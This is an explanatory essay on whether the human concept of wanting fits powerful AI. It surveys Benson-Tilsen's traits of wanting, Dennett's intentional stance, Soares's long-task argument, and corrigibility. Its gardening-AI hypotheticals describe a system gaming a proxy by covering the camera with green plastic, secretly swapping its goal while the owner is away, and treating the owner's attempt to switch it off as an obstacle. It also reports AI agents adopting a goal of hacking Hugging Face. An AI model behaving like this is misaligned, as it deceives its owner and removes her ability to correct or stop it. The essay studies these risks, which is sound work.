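# Whether the human concept of wanting fits powerful AI, and what could replace it

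## What it means to say that a person or a machine wants something

To want something, in the everyday sense, is to desire it or aim at it. People learn this idea by living among other people, and they use it to explain and predict what others do. They now apply it to artificial intelligence too. The mathematician Levine (2026) observes in *Math for AI safety* that when an AI agent (a program that acts on its own in pursuit of a goal) books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such talk is literally true of machines. They also disagree about the more practical question of whether the predictions people make from what someone wants still hold for a machine, especially one far better than any person at finding ways to achieve an outcome.

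Suppose a woman wants to keep a good garden. Anyone who knows this can infer more about how she will act. She will work around obstacles. If slugs eat the lettuces, she will try beer traps or copper tape, or grow beans instead. She will interpret "good" sensibly, so nobody has to tell her that plastic roses don't count or that she shouldn't poison the neighbour's sycamore to get more light. She will also limit what she sacrifices for the garden. She won't sell the house to pay for a greenhouse, and if her daughter marries in the driest week of July, she will go to the wedding even if the dahlias wilt.

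These inferences are so familiar that they hardly feel like inferences, but the sentence "she wants a good garden" does not contain them. Listeners supply them from what they know about people, who get tired, care about other things, and grew up hearing their elders praise and criticise gardens. A friend who learned that she had sold her house to pay for a greenhouse would think that something had gone wrong with her, not that she simply wanted a good garden more than most people do.

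An AI could take her place. Its owner might instruct it in words, by giving a language model control of the sprinklers and an account at the nursery and typing "keep a good garden". A language model is a program that learned to produce text by predicting the next word across a vast body of human writing. Or a developer might train the AI by reinforcement learning, a method that scores a system's actions with numbers and adjusts the system so that it scores higher. Levine warns that a system trained this way often doesn't want high scores once it leaves training, especially if its new surroundings differ from the old ones. In both cases somebody has set the machine a goal, but what it ended up aiming at is a separate question.

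Of the three inferences about the gardener, working round obstacles seems the safest to apply to a machine, since a system that gives up when the hose splits is not much use. Even this needs checking. A thermostat appears to pursue a warm room, but Levine asks what happens if someone wires its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. The room cools, the thermostat calls for more, and the room gets colder still. The thermostat appeared to pursue warmth only because it was wired to a heater. The other two inferences are harder to assess. The gardening system might understand "good" as the woman does, or its standard might match hers for every garden anyone has seen so far and differ on the next one. As for stopping in time, the machine has no life for the garden to ruin. The owner's life, her savings and the neighbour's sycamore are at risk, and whether the machine spares them depends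 on what else, if anything, affects its choices.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of good aims as systems grow more capable, because a system with quite different objectives may benefit from appearing helpful. It also describes the evidence for deliberate scheming by AI systems as limited so far and often anecdotal.

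### The vocabulary

Wanting is a pretheoretic concept, meaning an idea in ordinary use that no theory has yet defined. "Fish" was once another, and it covered whales until biologists found it more useful to leave them out. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of revision explication, and in 1950 he described the task as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* gives the example of "warm", which science replaced with "warmer than" and then with a temperature in degrees. An explication may overrule ordinary usage, as it did with whales, if the new concept is more useful.

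Carnap also expected people to say which use of a word they mean to sharpen before they start. The logician Alfred Tarski, for example, gave an exact account of "true" as it occurs in "true sentence", but not as it occurs in "true friend". The word "want" may also have uses that should be separated. Carnap's method allows one concept for predicting what a gardening system will do next and another for judging whether it enjoys gardening.

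In AI research, the usual candidate to replace wanting is goal-directedness, the degree to which a system acts so as to bring about some outcome. Researchers disagree about its exact definition. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a mouse that starts in the middle of a small grid, with cheese either to its left or to its right. If the mouse heads for the cheese whichever side it is on, the assumption that it is trying to reach the cheese predicts its moves very well, and the mouse counts as highly goal-directed towards cheese. If it wanders at random, the assumption doesn't help predict its moves, and the mouse scores zero. This definition allows for degrees and doesn't mention feelings.

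A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that are preferred more. Say the gardener's numbers are 10 for a rose garden, 6 for a plain lawn and 0 for bare gravel. They describe the risks she will take as well as the order of her preferences. Suppose a landscaper offers her roses with probability *p* and gravel otherwise. His offer has an average utility of 10*p*, so she prefers a guaranteed lawn when *p* is below 0.6 and his offer when *p* is above 0.6.

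The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among such gambles meet four conditions behaves as if she were maximising the average of some utility function. As Levine sets them out, the conditions are these:

- she can compare any two gambles;
- her preferences never run in a circle;
- small changes in the odds do not abruptly reverse them;
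- mixing both gambles, in the same proportion, with the same third one leaves her preference between them as it was.

The scale is arbitrary, since multiplying every number by the same positive amount, or adding the same amount to each, changes none of her choices. The words "as if" matter because the theorem does not show that the gardener does sums in her head or feels anything about gravel. It also does not show that real people meet the conditions.

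A proxy is something measurable that people use in place of what they care about. Levine gives the example of a company that intends its content recommender to benefit users but never defines "benefit", and measures success by the time users spend on the platform. Content that leaves people angry, anxious or addicted can score well because it holds their attention.

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone puts pressure on them in order to control something. What people now call Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once the measure itself becomes the target. Imagine that the gardening system earns points for the share of green in a daily photograph. In ordinary gardens green goes with health, near enough. Once the points depend on it, artificial turf beats a lawn in August, and a sheet of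 green plastic in front of the lens beats both. (The law has several varieties, with different causes; *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, describes four.)

The harder the system searches, the sooner it will find the plastic sheet. *Embedded Agency* defines optimisation as any procedure that does significant computational work to find something that scores highly on some objective. A strong optimiser searches so widely or so well that it finds options far outside ordinary human experience. A weak one, asked for the greenest photograph, might compare the twelve planting plans in a gardening book, any of which the owner could accept. A strong one would also consider the plastic, the camera's colour settings, and schemes that no gardener has ever thought of. Testing the weak system gives little warning of this because, as *Embedded Agency* notes, a proxy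 may show no sign of breaking down under weak optimisation and then fail sharply once the search leaves the familiar range.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about whether an AI wants something often mix up what a person wants, what wanting is, and whether a machine has it.

The content of a person's want can be unclear, even to her. A gardener who says she wants "a good garden" may mean vegetables, her neighbours' admiration, or an hour a day when nobody speaks to her, and she may not know which. *Embedded Agency* lists "We don't know what we want" as one of the two main problems for anyone trying to pass human goals on to a machine. Watching her gives only limited evidence. If she waters a dead shrub every evening, she may want it alive and believe that it is, or she may know it is dead and want an excuse to be outdoors. Levine points out that the same behaviour fits many combinations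 of goals and beliefs about the world, and that nobody can infer both from behaviour alone without further assumptions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who desires tea. Typically, she will make herself a cup. If she can't do so at once, she will feel the urge to. She will also find the thought of tea pleasant, keep thinking about it, and judge that tea seems a good idea. Philosophers disagree about which of these is the desire and which merely accompany it. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. Critics object that, by this definition, a woman who tends to stutter desires to stutter. Many defenders therefore say that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about.

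Rival theories explain desire in terms of pleasure, the appearance of goodness, or the way a desired thing keeps drawing a person's attention. Galen Strawson, who defends a pleasure theory, holds that desiring anything requires consciousness. Timothy Schroeder identifies desire with a form of learning from reward that he says happens unconsciously. His theory implies that a creature unable to move or feel could still have desires.

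These disputes hardly matter for the gardener, who passes every test, but they decide whether the gardening system wants anything. If the system feels nothing and replants after every frost, it wants the garden on the simple action theory but wants nothing on Strawson's. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise smaller puzzles about the mouse and its cheese in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They ask whether wanting cheese tomorrow counts as wanting cheese, and whether a creature wants cheese if it wants cheese with olives but has no interest in cheese alone. They say nobody asked such questions before because the answers did not matter until now.

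Whether a machine wants anything depends on the theory one adopts and on facts about the machine. Levine describes an "old reflex" to say that software cannot have goals and that the goal belongs solely to the human operator. He thinks this is right about calculators and compilers. For AI agents, he increasingly finds it useful to take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. His most striking example is from July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They got that goal from another AI agent, not from a human. This is a problem for the view that the goal always belongs to the operator. It does not affect Strawson's position, because the stance can be useful for prediction whether or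 not the system feels anything.

Mixing the questions produces bad arguments in both directions. One is that an AI is only software, so it won't get in the way when someone tries to switch it off. This assumes that wanting requires feeling, but even if it does, we can't predict from that how the system will behave. Another is that an AI can explain exactly what a woman means by a good garden, so it will look after hers. This confuses knowing what she wants with wanting the same thing.

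People who write about whether machines want things give four main answers. The first is that the human concept of wanting combines several traits, such as persistence and restraint, and a machine may have some without the others. The second is that wanting is a pattern in behaviour, so a system wants whatever it keeps steering towards despite varied obstacles, regardless of what happens inside it. The third is that models trained on human writing inherit human wants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) take a similar view in *The Persona Selection Model*, where they compare an AI assistant to a character in a story and recommend reasoning about its psychology in human terms. The fourth is that machines want nothing, or that there is no objective fact about what they want. Rajcic and Søgaard take the latter position, arguing that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well somebody's chosen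 model fits the system.

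## The view that human wanting joins traits that may come apart in AI

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher who writes online as TsviBT, thinks a machine may have some of the traits that make up human wanting without the others. In *Human wanting* (2023), he starts by asking, as many in his field do, how anyone could build an artificial general intelligence that wants not to kill everyone and also wants to do something very useful. Using the word "wants" here compares the machine to a human, and he lists what that comparison implies.

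### Nine traits

He lists nine things that are true when a person wants something "in a deep sense". He doesn't describe a machine that lacks each one, but the gardening system can provide examples.

When a person deeply wants something, it has a good chance of happening, and if it doesn't, that is because it was difficult or required large sacrifices. A machine can lack this trait and still have excellent judgement. A language model might understand exactly what its owner means by a good garden and propose nothing extreme, but then lose track of its watering schedule in the third week, so that the lettuces die even though keeping them alive was easy. If a person let that happen every summer, her friends would start to say she didn't really want a garden.

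The person uses whatever she learns to pursue what she wants. For Benson-Tilsen, this learning includes new skills and ways of thinking as well as facts. He adds that she won't use it to destroy her chances of getting what she wants, or to seriously harm other things people care about. A machine could meet part of this condition and fail the rest. For example, a gardening system that learned some hydrology might use all of it to help the roses, and drain every well in the street.

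A person who lacks the ability to get what she wants looks for ways to gain it. A gardener who can't graft apple trees, for example, takes a course. A chess program searches millions of positions for a winning line, but it doesn't look for a faster computer. Owners may be glad when a machine lacks this trait, since few people would want a sprinkler controller that tried to become more powerful so it could water the garden better.

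A person who wants a good garden interprets that goal sensibly, even when someone else gave it to her in ambiguous words. She also stops before pursuing it so far that the result is no longer good. These two traits look alike, but one can fail without the other. An AI system that covers the garden camera's lens with green plastic has misinterpreted the goal, however persistent and inventive it is. Another system might judge every ordinary garden just as the owner would but pursue the goal too far, improving her garden until lamps burn over the beds all night and nobody may walk on the grass.

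She also doesn't pretend to pursue it and then swap it for something else at the last minute. This trait is the hardest to check from outside. Suppose a system prefers gravel and can predict that its owner would replace it if she found out. It could tend the roses perfectly for three years, then put down gravel when she goes abroad. Until then, it would behave just like a system with all nine traits.

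A gardener who wants her roses to thrive stands up for that goal in negotiation or conflict, where these are appropriate. A machine might be too obliging to do this. It could keep the roses alive through frost, drought and greenfly, then dig them up because a delivery driver said he would prefer a parking space.

All these things remain true of her as she learns, reflects, gains abilities and changes her mind about fundamental matters. She also wants them to remain true, and acts to keep them true when her own growth threatens them. A gardener who has won a prize, for example, may notice that she is planting for the judges, and stop. A machine might lose its good traits in an upgrade, or keep them only because engineers tested it afterwards and repaired the damage, while nothing in the machine itself registered a loss. In a short forum post, Benson-Tilsen complains that his field has never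 understood this problem, which he calls reflective stability. He argues that a highly capable mind must have a source of knowledge, and that this source involves deep change. If he is right, the aims of the most capable machines are also the most exposed to disturbance.

Benson-Tilsen also calls wanting "specifiable", meaning that people can sometimes choose to want a thing, or choose for another person to want it. For example, the woman can hire a gardener, explain what she likes, and expect him to make that his own aim while he works for her.

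### What the concept takes for granted

To say that an AI wants something, and to mean what one would mean of a person, is therefore to assume a good deal. Benson-Tilsen finds five claims in the concept:

- all these traits apply to the way the agent wants;
- the traits can exist together;
- it is possible to specify what the agent wants;
- this sort of wanting is what goes on in a human when people say that she wants something;
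- wanting is a real unit, so that closer study will keep finding connections within it.

He considers these claims dubious for humans and more dubious for other minds. Even the claim that the traits can exist together, which may seem the safest, is uncertain for other minds. Most people know somebody who appears to have all the traits, but traits that are compatible in a person of ordinary abilities might conflict in a stronger mind, or in one that works for somebody else. For example, a system that defends the garden and interprets its owner's wishes sensibly can't do both once she decides to replace the garden with a swimming pool.

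Whether wanting is a real unit affects how well some of its traits predict the others. Gold is a real unit, so anybody who identifies a metal as gold from its density can also say at what temperature it will melt. "Weed" is a much looser grouping, because the main thing weeds share is that gardeners don't want them. A machine that shows four of the traits of wanting probably has the other five if wanting resembles gold, but the four are little evidence of the rest if it resembles weeds.

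*Human wanting* also lists nearly forty contrasts between kinds of human want. Many of them are hard to reconcile with a simple definition, such as one in which wanting an outcome means acting to bring it about and a utility function records how much one wants each outcome.

Some wants depend on context. A person may like talking to a neighbour when he is around but never seek him out, and a lawyer may want to be cutthroat at work but not at home. Requiring steady pursuit in every setting excludes both wants from the definition, but requiring it in only one setting means the lawyer counts as wanting to be cutthroat without qualification.

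Wants can also cover only some outcomes. Someone can want to listen to Shostakovich without having any view about what happens to the Andromeda galaxy next century. Anyone who writes a utility function for her has to invent preferences about Andromeda on her behalf. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't supply them, because it applies only to agents who can compare any two gambles, and she can't. The invented preferences are harmless while nobody can affect Andromeda, but a sufficiently powerful optimiser might act on them.

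Other wants are inconsistent. A person may want to live among beings who can choose with complete freedom, and also want a guarantee that there is no torture anywhere. No outcome satisfies both wants. The definition must either leave out one of them or imply that she wants something impossible, and a machine trying to help her cannot use it to decide what to do.

People also differ in the range of means they will consider to get what they want. One chess player tries to win by finding the soundest moves, while another would also bribe his opponent, inject him with a sedative, or hack the computer that records the result. On the simple definition, both want the same thing, a win. Anyone about to play one of them would like to know which kind of player he is, and anyone about to switch on a strong optimiser would like to know what means it will consider.

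Some wants are about how a person thinks, such as wanting to consider all sides of a question or not to rationalise. These wants don't favour any particular conclusion. A theorist could count "she thought honestly" as an outcome, but an agent could then score well by avoiding every question on which it is hard to be honest.

People also have wants they don't endorse. A man may want to avoid talking to people but wish he didn't. A machine that learned his wants from his behaviour would help him stay at home.

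Finally, a want may or may not survive what Benson-Tilsen calls an ontological crisis, a change in someone's basic picture of the world. He thinks care about consciousness should survive a move from brains to minds that run on silicon. By contrast, he says that what people used to call God, a process of building shared values, has died with little to replace it. The simple definition assumes a fixed description of the outcome, so it can't account for what a want becomes when that description no longer fits the world.

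A theorist could adjust the definition to handle any one of these cases. Benson-Tilsen thinks simpler or more theoretical ideas of wanting may still be useful starting points despite this variety, but he rejects drawing the usual human conclusions from them without further analysis. One contrast on his list may also explain why the gardener knows when to stop. At any moment, a person may think of herself as a delegate of her whole self, past and future, and know that pushing her current pursuit too hard would harm her other values.

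### Describing values and setting them

In an earlier essay, *Descriptive vs. specifiable values* (2022), Benson-Tilsen distinguishes knowing what an agent wants from knowing how to change what it wants. A machine's owner might have the first kind of knowledge without the second. A descriptive account treats an agent's behaviour as a reasonable, if limited, attempt to push the world in certain directions. This is enough for someone who wants to help the agent, because she can push in the same directions. The score for how well "it wants cheese" predicts a mouse's moves is also descriptive in this sense.

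Specifiable values require answers to harder questions, which he puts roughly as follows:

- What made the agent have these values and not others?
- In what circumstances will it keep them, given that it might rewrite itself?
- How could someone change its values in a chosen direction, so that it has a particular different effect on the world?
- How could someone alter the process that produced it, so that it ends up with other values of their choosing?

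He suggests replacing "values" in these questions with "what directions a mind ends up pushing the world in", to avoid assumptions about what values are. An owner who notices that her system favours roses knows enough to order rose food. If she would prefer vegetables, she needs to know what to adjust and whether the adjustment will last after the system learns more.

In one textbook design, the answer looks easy. The agent predicts what world each available action would lead to. A separate component, the utility function, scores each predicted world, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected score. To get vegetables, the owner changes the utility function so that vegetable gardens score 10 and rose gardens score 2. Nothing else changes, and the agent now uses all its knowledge and skill to grow vegetables.

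Benson-Tilsen doubts that even this case is so clear. The function scores possible worlds, so the agent must already have some understanding of which worlds are possible. Gaining that understanding might also change the agent's values. Suppose the owner wrote her function when the system divided living things into plants and animals. The system then learns about fungi, and about lichens, which are partnerships between a fungus and algae or bacteria. The function as she wrote it doesn't determine whether a bed of lichen counts as a vegetable garden, so something else has to. He also points to the problems of embedded agency, which arise because a real agent is part of the world it acts on.

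Humans don't have a goal component even as separate as this. He says many inbuilt things affect what people do but don't fully constitute what people call their values. Developers don't install a separate goal component in a language model either. Training adjusts billions of numbers together, and none of them is labeled "goal".

### Where a value is

Benson-Tilsen returned to this problem in *Ah Motiva 2* (November 2025), where he treats "values" as a promissory idea. Anyone who uses the word is betting that today's loose notion will be revised into a good set of concepts. He says these concepts should help people specify the ultimate effects of a highly capable mind. He therefore prefers not to fix a definition at the start.

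His main claim about human values is that they are spread across the whole mind. He gives friendship as an example. It is partly a pattern of attention, since people notice a friend across the street more readily than a faint acquaintance, and partly a set of skills and habits that work best when the friend is there. These parts also repair one another. Catching sight of a friend who has been drifting away can bring back the caring. If somebody deleted all the "mere models" of the friend and left only a feeling of warmth on meeting, he expects the feeling might soon fade, because nothing would draw the two back into their old ways.

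He finds the same pattern in liking blueberries, which seems simpler. The circuits that control his hands have adapted to picking blueberries up, his visual system brings them to his attention, and his spatial memory keeps track of the nearest ones. A critic could say that these only serve the value, which lies deeper. He replies that nobody can like blueberries without knowing what they are, and that people learn this by handling them or by some equivalent means. The hands could be different, but something has to do what hands do.

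The reply shows that a value needs some connection with the world, but not that the connection is part of the value. Similarly, a map is useless to someone who can't read, but the ability to read isn't part of the map. Benson-Tilsen asks whether a more cleanly designed mind could keep its values separate from its abilities, and answers "Maybe!" He claims only that human values are spread out at present, and even that claim rests on examples from everyday life rather than studies of the brain.

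He gives his own counterexample. People who value parliamentary government want a particular procedure to settle questions, including questions nobody has thought of yet. This value can stay separate from everything else, much as a table, in his comparison, touches the things resting on it but remains separate from them. But such a value stays in control only if it can deal with what is new. If a parliament can't understand a powerful new technology, power will pass to whoever does. The new thing might even be a way of thinking. To ban it, the parliament would need an "Understanding Police", who would have to understand it themselves to recognise it. So a designer who managed to put an AI's values in a separate component would still have to make sure that the component kept up with what the rest of the machine learned.

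### Objections

People often lack some of the nine traits. They give up on easy things, sacrifice their families to an obsession, and betray causes they once served sincerely. Benson-Tilsen knows this, and his own list includes politicians who lose a heartfelt desire to serve the voters. He can answer that the nine traits belong only to wanting "in a deep sense". But if wanting counts as deep only when all nine are present, then the claim that deep wanting brings all nine is true by definition, and observing people can't test it. His warning about machines still holds, because if knowing what a person wants is an unreliable guide to the rest of her conduct, there is even less reason to rely on the same inference for a machine.

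Perhaps a simpler notion, such as caring about something at all, would be enough. In 2023, people argued about this in the comments on Matthew Barnett's forum post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Barnett observed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, generally did what he intended instead of what he literally said, and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He said explicitly that he was not claiming it cared about human values. On his account, GPT-4 had the trait of sane interpretation, but it remained open whether it had the others.

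Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, replied that getting something into an AI's predictions is different from getting it into its preferences. Another commenter explained why the first might be easier. A defect of reasoning that stops an AI from understanding human psychology will probably make it worse at astrophysics too, so training that improves its reasoning in general tends to correct the defect. Caring less about human welfare needn't make it any worse at astrophysics, so the same training might not correct that. This is the best reason in the exchange to expect an AI to have one of the traits without the others, because it identifies a process that would produce such an AI. Barnett's evidence fits this explanation, but would also fit a model that had acquired both the predictions and the preferences.

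A critic then challenged the whole distinction. He asked how people who say a model doesn't really care could know this, and wrote, "What does it even mean for that claim to be true or false?" He saw no basis for confidence that a language model only predicts and never chooses or wants to complete its tasks. He argued that if developers can steer how a model behaves, that is real evidence that they have some control over its motivations.

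One reply offered *Human wanting* as a way to make the claim concrete. Its author thought many of the traits listed there fit existing AI systems poorly or not at all. He asked anyone who preferred a simpler concept, such as "caring at all", to say exactly what it was and why they expected current training methods to hold up once AI became capable of more complicated kinds of wanting. He would accept that a complete emulation of a human brain cared about things, but he thought any other AI would probably need roughly human-level ability to do so.

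He also argued from the way language models work. They produce text a word or a fragment at a time, with one pass through the network for each. Suppose someone asks for the recipe for a dangerous chemical, and the answer will begin with either "Sorry" or "Here". That first word mostly determines whether the model complies, so whatever motivates the model has to act within a single pass. A person might wonder who is asking, weigh the consequences, consult a gut feeling, write an answer and then reconsider it. This argument is now much weaker, because many language models write out long reasoning before they answer, so their decisions no longer have to fit into one pass. His other prediction, which doesn't depend on this argument, was that motivation would not grow more complex in step with ability. He thought a future AI might combine the capacity for superhuman intelligence with the motivational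 system of a mouse or a lizard. The critic called the reply excellent and broadly agreed with it.

Another participant in the discussion said that current language models do care about people's preferences. For him the question was whether powerful models would care robustly, meaning that they would care about nothing else that would interfere, extend the care correctly to new cases, and keep it when they searched much harder for ways to reach their goals. This seems the best defence of the simpler notion, and it also shows the notion's limits. "It cares" can fairly describe a model in familiar situations, but "robustly" has to cover much of what Benson-Tilsen put into his nine traits, and someone still has to check each part.

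It is far from clear how researchers would check an AI system for these traits. One reader of *Human wanting* thought that researchers had not yet worked out which aspects of wanting current reinforcement-learning agents show, or how to measure them objectively. Benson-Tilsen lists traits to look for but offers no tests for them, and no thresholds for deciding when a system has one. Some of the traits could be tested with simple experiments, such as blocking a system's usual route to a goal or having a stranger press it to give the goal up. It would be much harder to test whether a system will swap its goal at the last minute, or whether it will keep its traits through a kind of growth that no system has yet undergone.

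### Serving wants that can change

Benson-Tilsen gives human wanting two roles in AI alignment. First, people who describe or design an AI can draw hypotheses from it and then check them, because it is the most familiar example of how a mind can bring things about. Second, human wants are what the AI is supposed to serve, however the AI works and however ambiguous and inconsistent those wants are.

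Those wants are also provisional, and people may properly revise them. The woman who asks for roses this year may discover next year that she had wanted somewhere quiet to sit all along. A machine that fixed on her first request would serve her badly, and a more capable machine could do more harm. He concludes that the AI must be correctable in every part, because every part affects which human wants get fulfilled. He accepts the awkward consequence that if the owner orders a change that would make the machine uncorrectable, it should warn her and then let her make the change.

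The usual term for this property is corrigibility. *Ah Motiva 2* describes how a corrigible mind would reason. Suppose the gardening system has worked out a planting plan and judges it to be good. It then considers that fallible people built both its planning and its idea of what is good, so the plan may only look good because something went wrong when they built the system. It therefore treats its goals as proxies for some further goal that it doesn't know, and its pursuit of them as a case of Goodhart's law.

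The gardener stands up for her garden and wants to go on caring about it, so she would resist anyone who tried to make her stop caring. A corrigible system has to let its owner make it stop. If Benson-Tilsen is right about what people need from AI, a machine with all nine human traits, directed at the garden, would not meet that need.

A reader of *Descriptive vs. specifiable values* proposed another way to make the AI cautious, by making it unsure how good each outcome is. Suppose it gives a plan a 90 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 10 per cent chance of being worth minus 1,000. The expected value is 9 minus 100, or minus 91, so it rejects the plan. Benson-Tilsen called the idea reasonable but pointed to a problem known as updated deference. Roughly, a machine that defers to people only because it is unsure will stop deferring once it expects to learn nothing more from them.

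Researchers disagree about whether corrigibility is an easier target than human values. Max Harms of MIRI regards corrigibility as the most plausible way to reach superhuman AI without losing control of it. Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI research fellow, debated him in Doom Debates' *AI Corrigibility Debate*, which introduced Gillen as not optimistic that corrigibility is an easier problem. Harms has proposed training an AI to be corrigible and giving it no other goal, but he told Robert Wiblin in October 2025 that essentially nobody had yet tested the idea in practice.

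## The view that wanting is a pattern in behaviour

Other writers apply the word "want" to machines by a weaker standard than Benson-Tilsen's, judging only by behaviour. The best-known philosophical version of this view builds on Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating a thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He argued that if people can reliably predict a thing's behaviour this way, it really does have beliefs and desires.

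### The intentional stance

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, explained the idea with a chess computer whose opponent can try to predict its next move in three ways. She can take the physical stance and trace the electricity through its circuits, which would work in principle but be hopelessly laborious. She can take the design stance and follow the program's instructions, assuming that every part works as designed. Or she can take the intentional stance, suppose that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and work out its best move. By 1971 the best chess computers had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the program, so the opponent's best hope was to treat the machine rather like a clever human.

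A decade later, Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) set out the method in general terms. The observer treats the thing as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe and want. It ought to believe mostly the truths that matter to it and that it has had a chance to learn, and what it ought to want depends on its situation and purpose. The observer then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. The gardener's neighbour does this without noticing when he sees her examine a chewed lettuce at dusk and expects her to be outside with a torch at ten.

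The method works on people, mice and even clams. It also seems to work on a lectern. If the lectern is assumed to believe that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and to want above all to remain there, the method correctly predicts that it will stay put. Dennett answers that this prediction adds nothing new, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The intentional stance is worth adopting when there is reason to think that evolution or engineers designed a thing well for its purposes, and when the other two stances are impractical.

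Dennett argues that someone who predicted people's behaviour from physics alone would miss something real. He is answering the worry that, on this view, desire is just a convenience for observers who can't do the physics. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a version of it, imagining Martians who could predict people particle by particle without ever thinking of anybody as wanting anything. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict exactly how his fingers will move and his vocal cords vibrate. But Dennett says they wouldn't see that countless other movements, even by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

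In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) made "real" more exact by proposing that a pattern exists in some data if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item. One of his examples is a grid of 900 dots that form black and white bars. Listing each dot as black or white takes 900 bits, or yes-or-no answers. If only nine dots are out of place, the grid can be described by giving the rule for the bars and listing the nine exceptions. Ten bits are enough to pick out any one of 900 dots, so listing the exceptions takes about 90 bits. The saving shrinks as the number of misplaced dots grows, and it disappears in Dennett's noisiest grid. "She wants a good garden" is a short rule of this kind. It has exceptions, such as the evening she forgot to turn off the hose, but it is much shorter than a record of everything she did.

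Two short rules may fit the same person about equally well. Dennett imagines two men, Brown and Jones, who disagree about what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Both accounts predict her behaviour reliably over the years, and both men attribute their failed predictions to noise. Yet Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself, and Jones does not. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact that settles which account described her real beliefs, even after she has acted. A machine's long record of harmless behaviour may therefore not show whether it will one day do something terrible.

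Dennett expected the stance to work on creatures quite unlike humans, because it assumes little about them. An observer on a distant planet who uses it assumes only that the inhabitants take in information, act, and do so rationally. She needn't assume that they share human pleasures or foibles. Dennett added that a chess computer's rationality is "pinched and artificial", since it only plays chess.

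### Soares's argument from long tasks

Nate Soares, who like Yudkowsky works at MIRI, used a similar idea in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023). People were asking when those who had predicted goal-pursuing AI would change their minds, since the language models of the time could do a great deal but didn't seem to want much. Soares replied that these models were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and he thought this was more or less the same fact as their not seeming to want much.

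He first argues that nobody can plan beforehand for every surprise in a long task, because the world is large and much of it is out of sight. If a biologist intends to run ten experiments, each with five possible results, a complete plan has to cover 5¹⁰ sequences of results, or nearly ten million. Anyone who succeeds must therefore look at what happens along the way and work out what to do next.

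After each surprise, the system must also head for the same target as before. If it switched targets whenever it met an obstacle, it would seldom reach the one it started with. So a system that does well at long tasks keeps returning to some target despite varied obstacles, and this is all Soares means by wanting "in the behaviorist sense". In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky, nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might begin to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

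Soares concludes that wanting and ability at long tasks arrive together. An AI that gained the ability without the wanting would be, he writes, "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise". He allows that a system can have some of both without having either in full. He also points to people, who have lasting targets such as a good meal and find new ways to get one after hunting their usual prey to extinction.

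He then adds, with what he admits is even less argument, that the system's target need not be the one its trainers rewarded or its users requested. Evolution favoured humans who left many descendants, but humans came to want good food, warm nights and admiring friends, and once they were clever enough, they invented birth control. One reader doubted that this would have surprised any aliens who were paying attention, because people have tried to avoid pregnancy since ancient times. If the reader is right, an attentive observer may notice small signs of a machine's real target before the difference matters.

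Together, the two claims describe a harmful kind of gardening system. Its developers reward it for healthy roses, but it comes to pursue something that accompanied healthy roses during training, perhaps a high reading on the moisture sensors. It pursues this with the resourcefulness it acquired by coping with drought, blackfly and late deliveries. When the owner notices the flooded beds and tries to switch the system off, it treats her as another obstacle.

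Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the argument in chapter 3 of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The chapter's online supplement, *Learning to Want*, explains that an AI "wants" something in their sense if it behaves as though it does, by reliably steering the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change. This applies whether or not the AI has anything like human feelings. The link between wanting and ability is looser here than it was in 2023. Building AIs that can do sufficiently impressive things will "tend to" make them want things, which allows for a few exceptions, whereas the 2023 argument treated such exceptions as close to contradictions.

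On this view, the concept of wanting should apply to powerful AI because it includes only what difficult tasks require. Of the three inferences about the gardener, it includes the one about working round obstacles and leaves out the ones about good sense and moderation. It also leaves out feeling, since Soares expects AI to lack the details of human emotion.

### A want that changes with the prompt

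Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, argued in the discussion of Soares's post that the definition covers systems that don't behave as Soares fears. Suppose somebody asks a language model which action would produce the most of some outcome, and it answers well. Christiano's test is to ask it the same question about a different outcome. If it answers equally well, it may want neither outcome and may simply be good at working out the consequences of actions.

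A prompted model can still satisfy the definition. Christiano pointed out that language models already suggested ways round obstacles when people asked them to, and would often reach the goal if someone connected them to equipment that could act. He argued that they therefore already wanted things by Soares's own standard, and that it was unclear what Soares meant by saying they didn't seem to. In the garden, the owner might type "keep the roses alive" in March and "clear the beds for a swimming pool" in June. The system would find ingenious ways to protect the roses from frost all spring, then be just as resourceful in digging them up. It would keep returning to its current target despite obstacles, even though she could change that target by typing a sentence.

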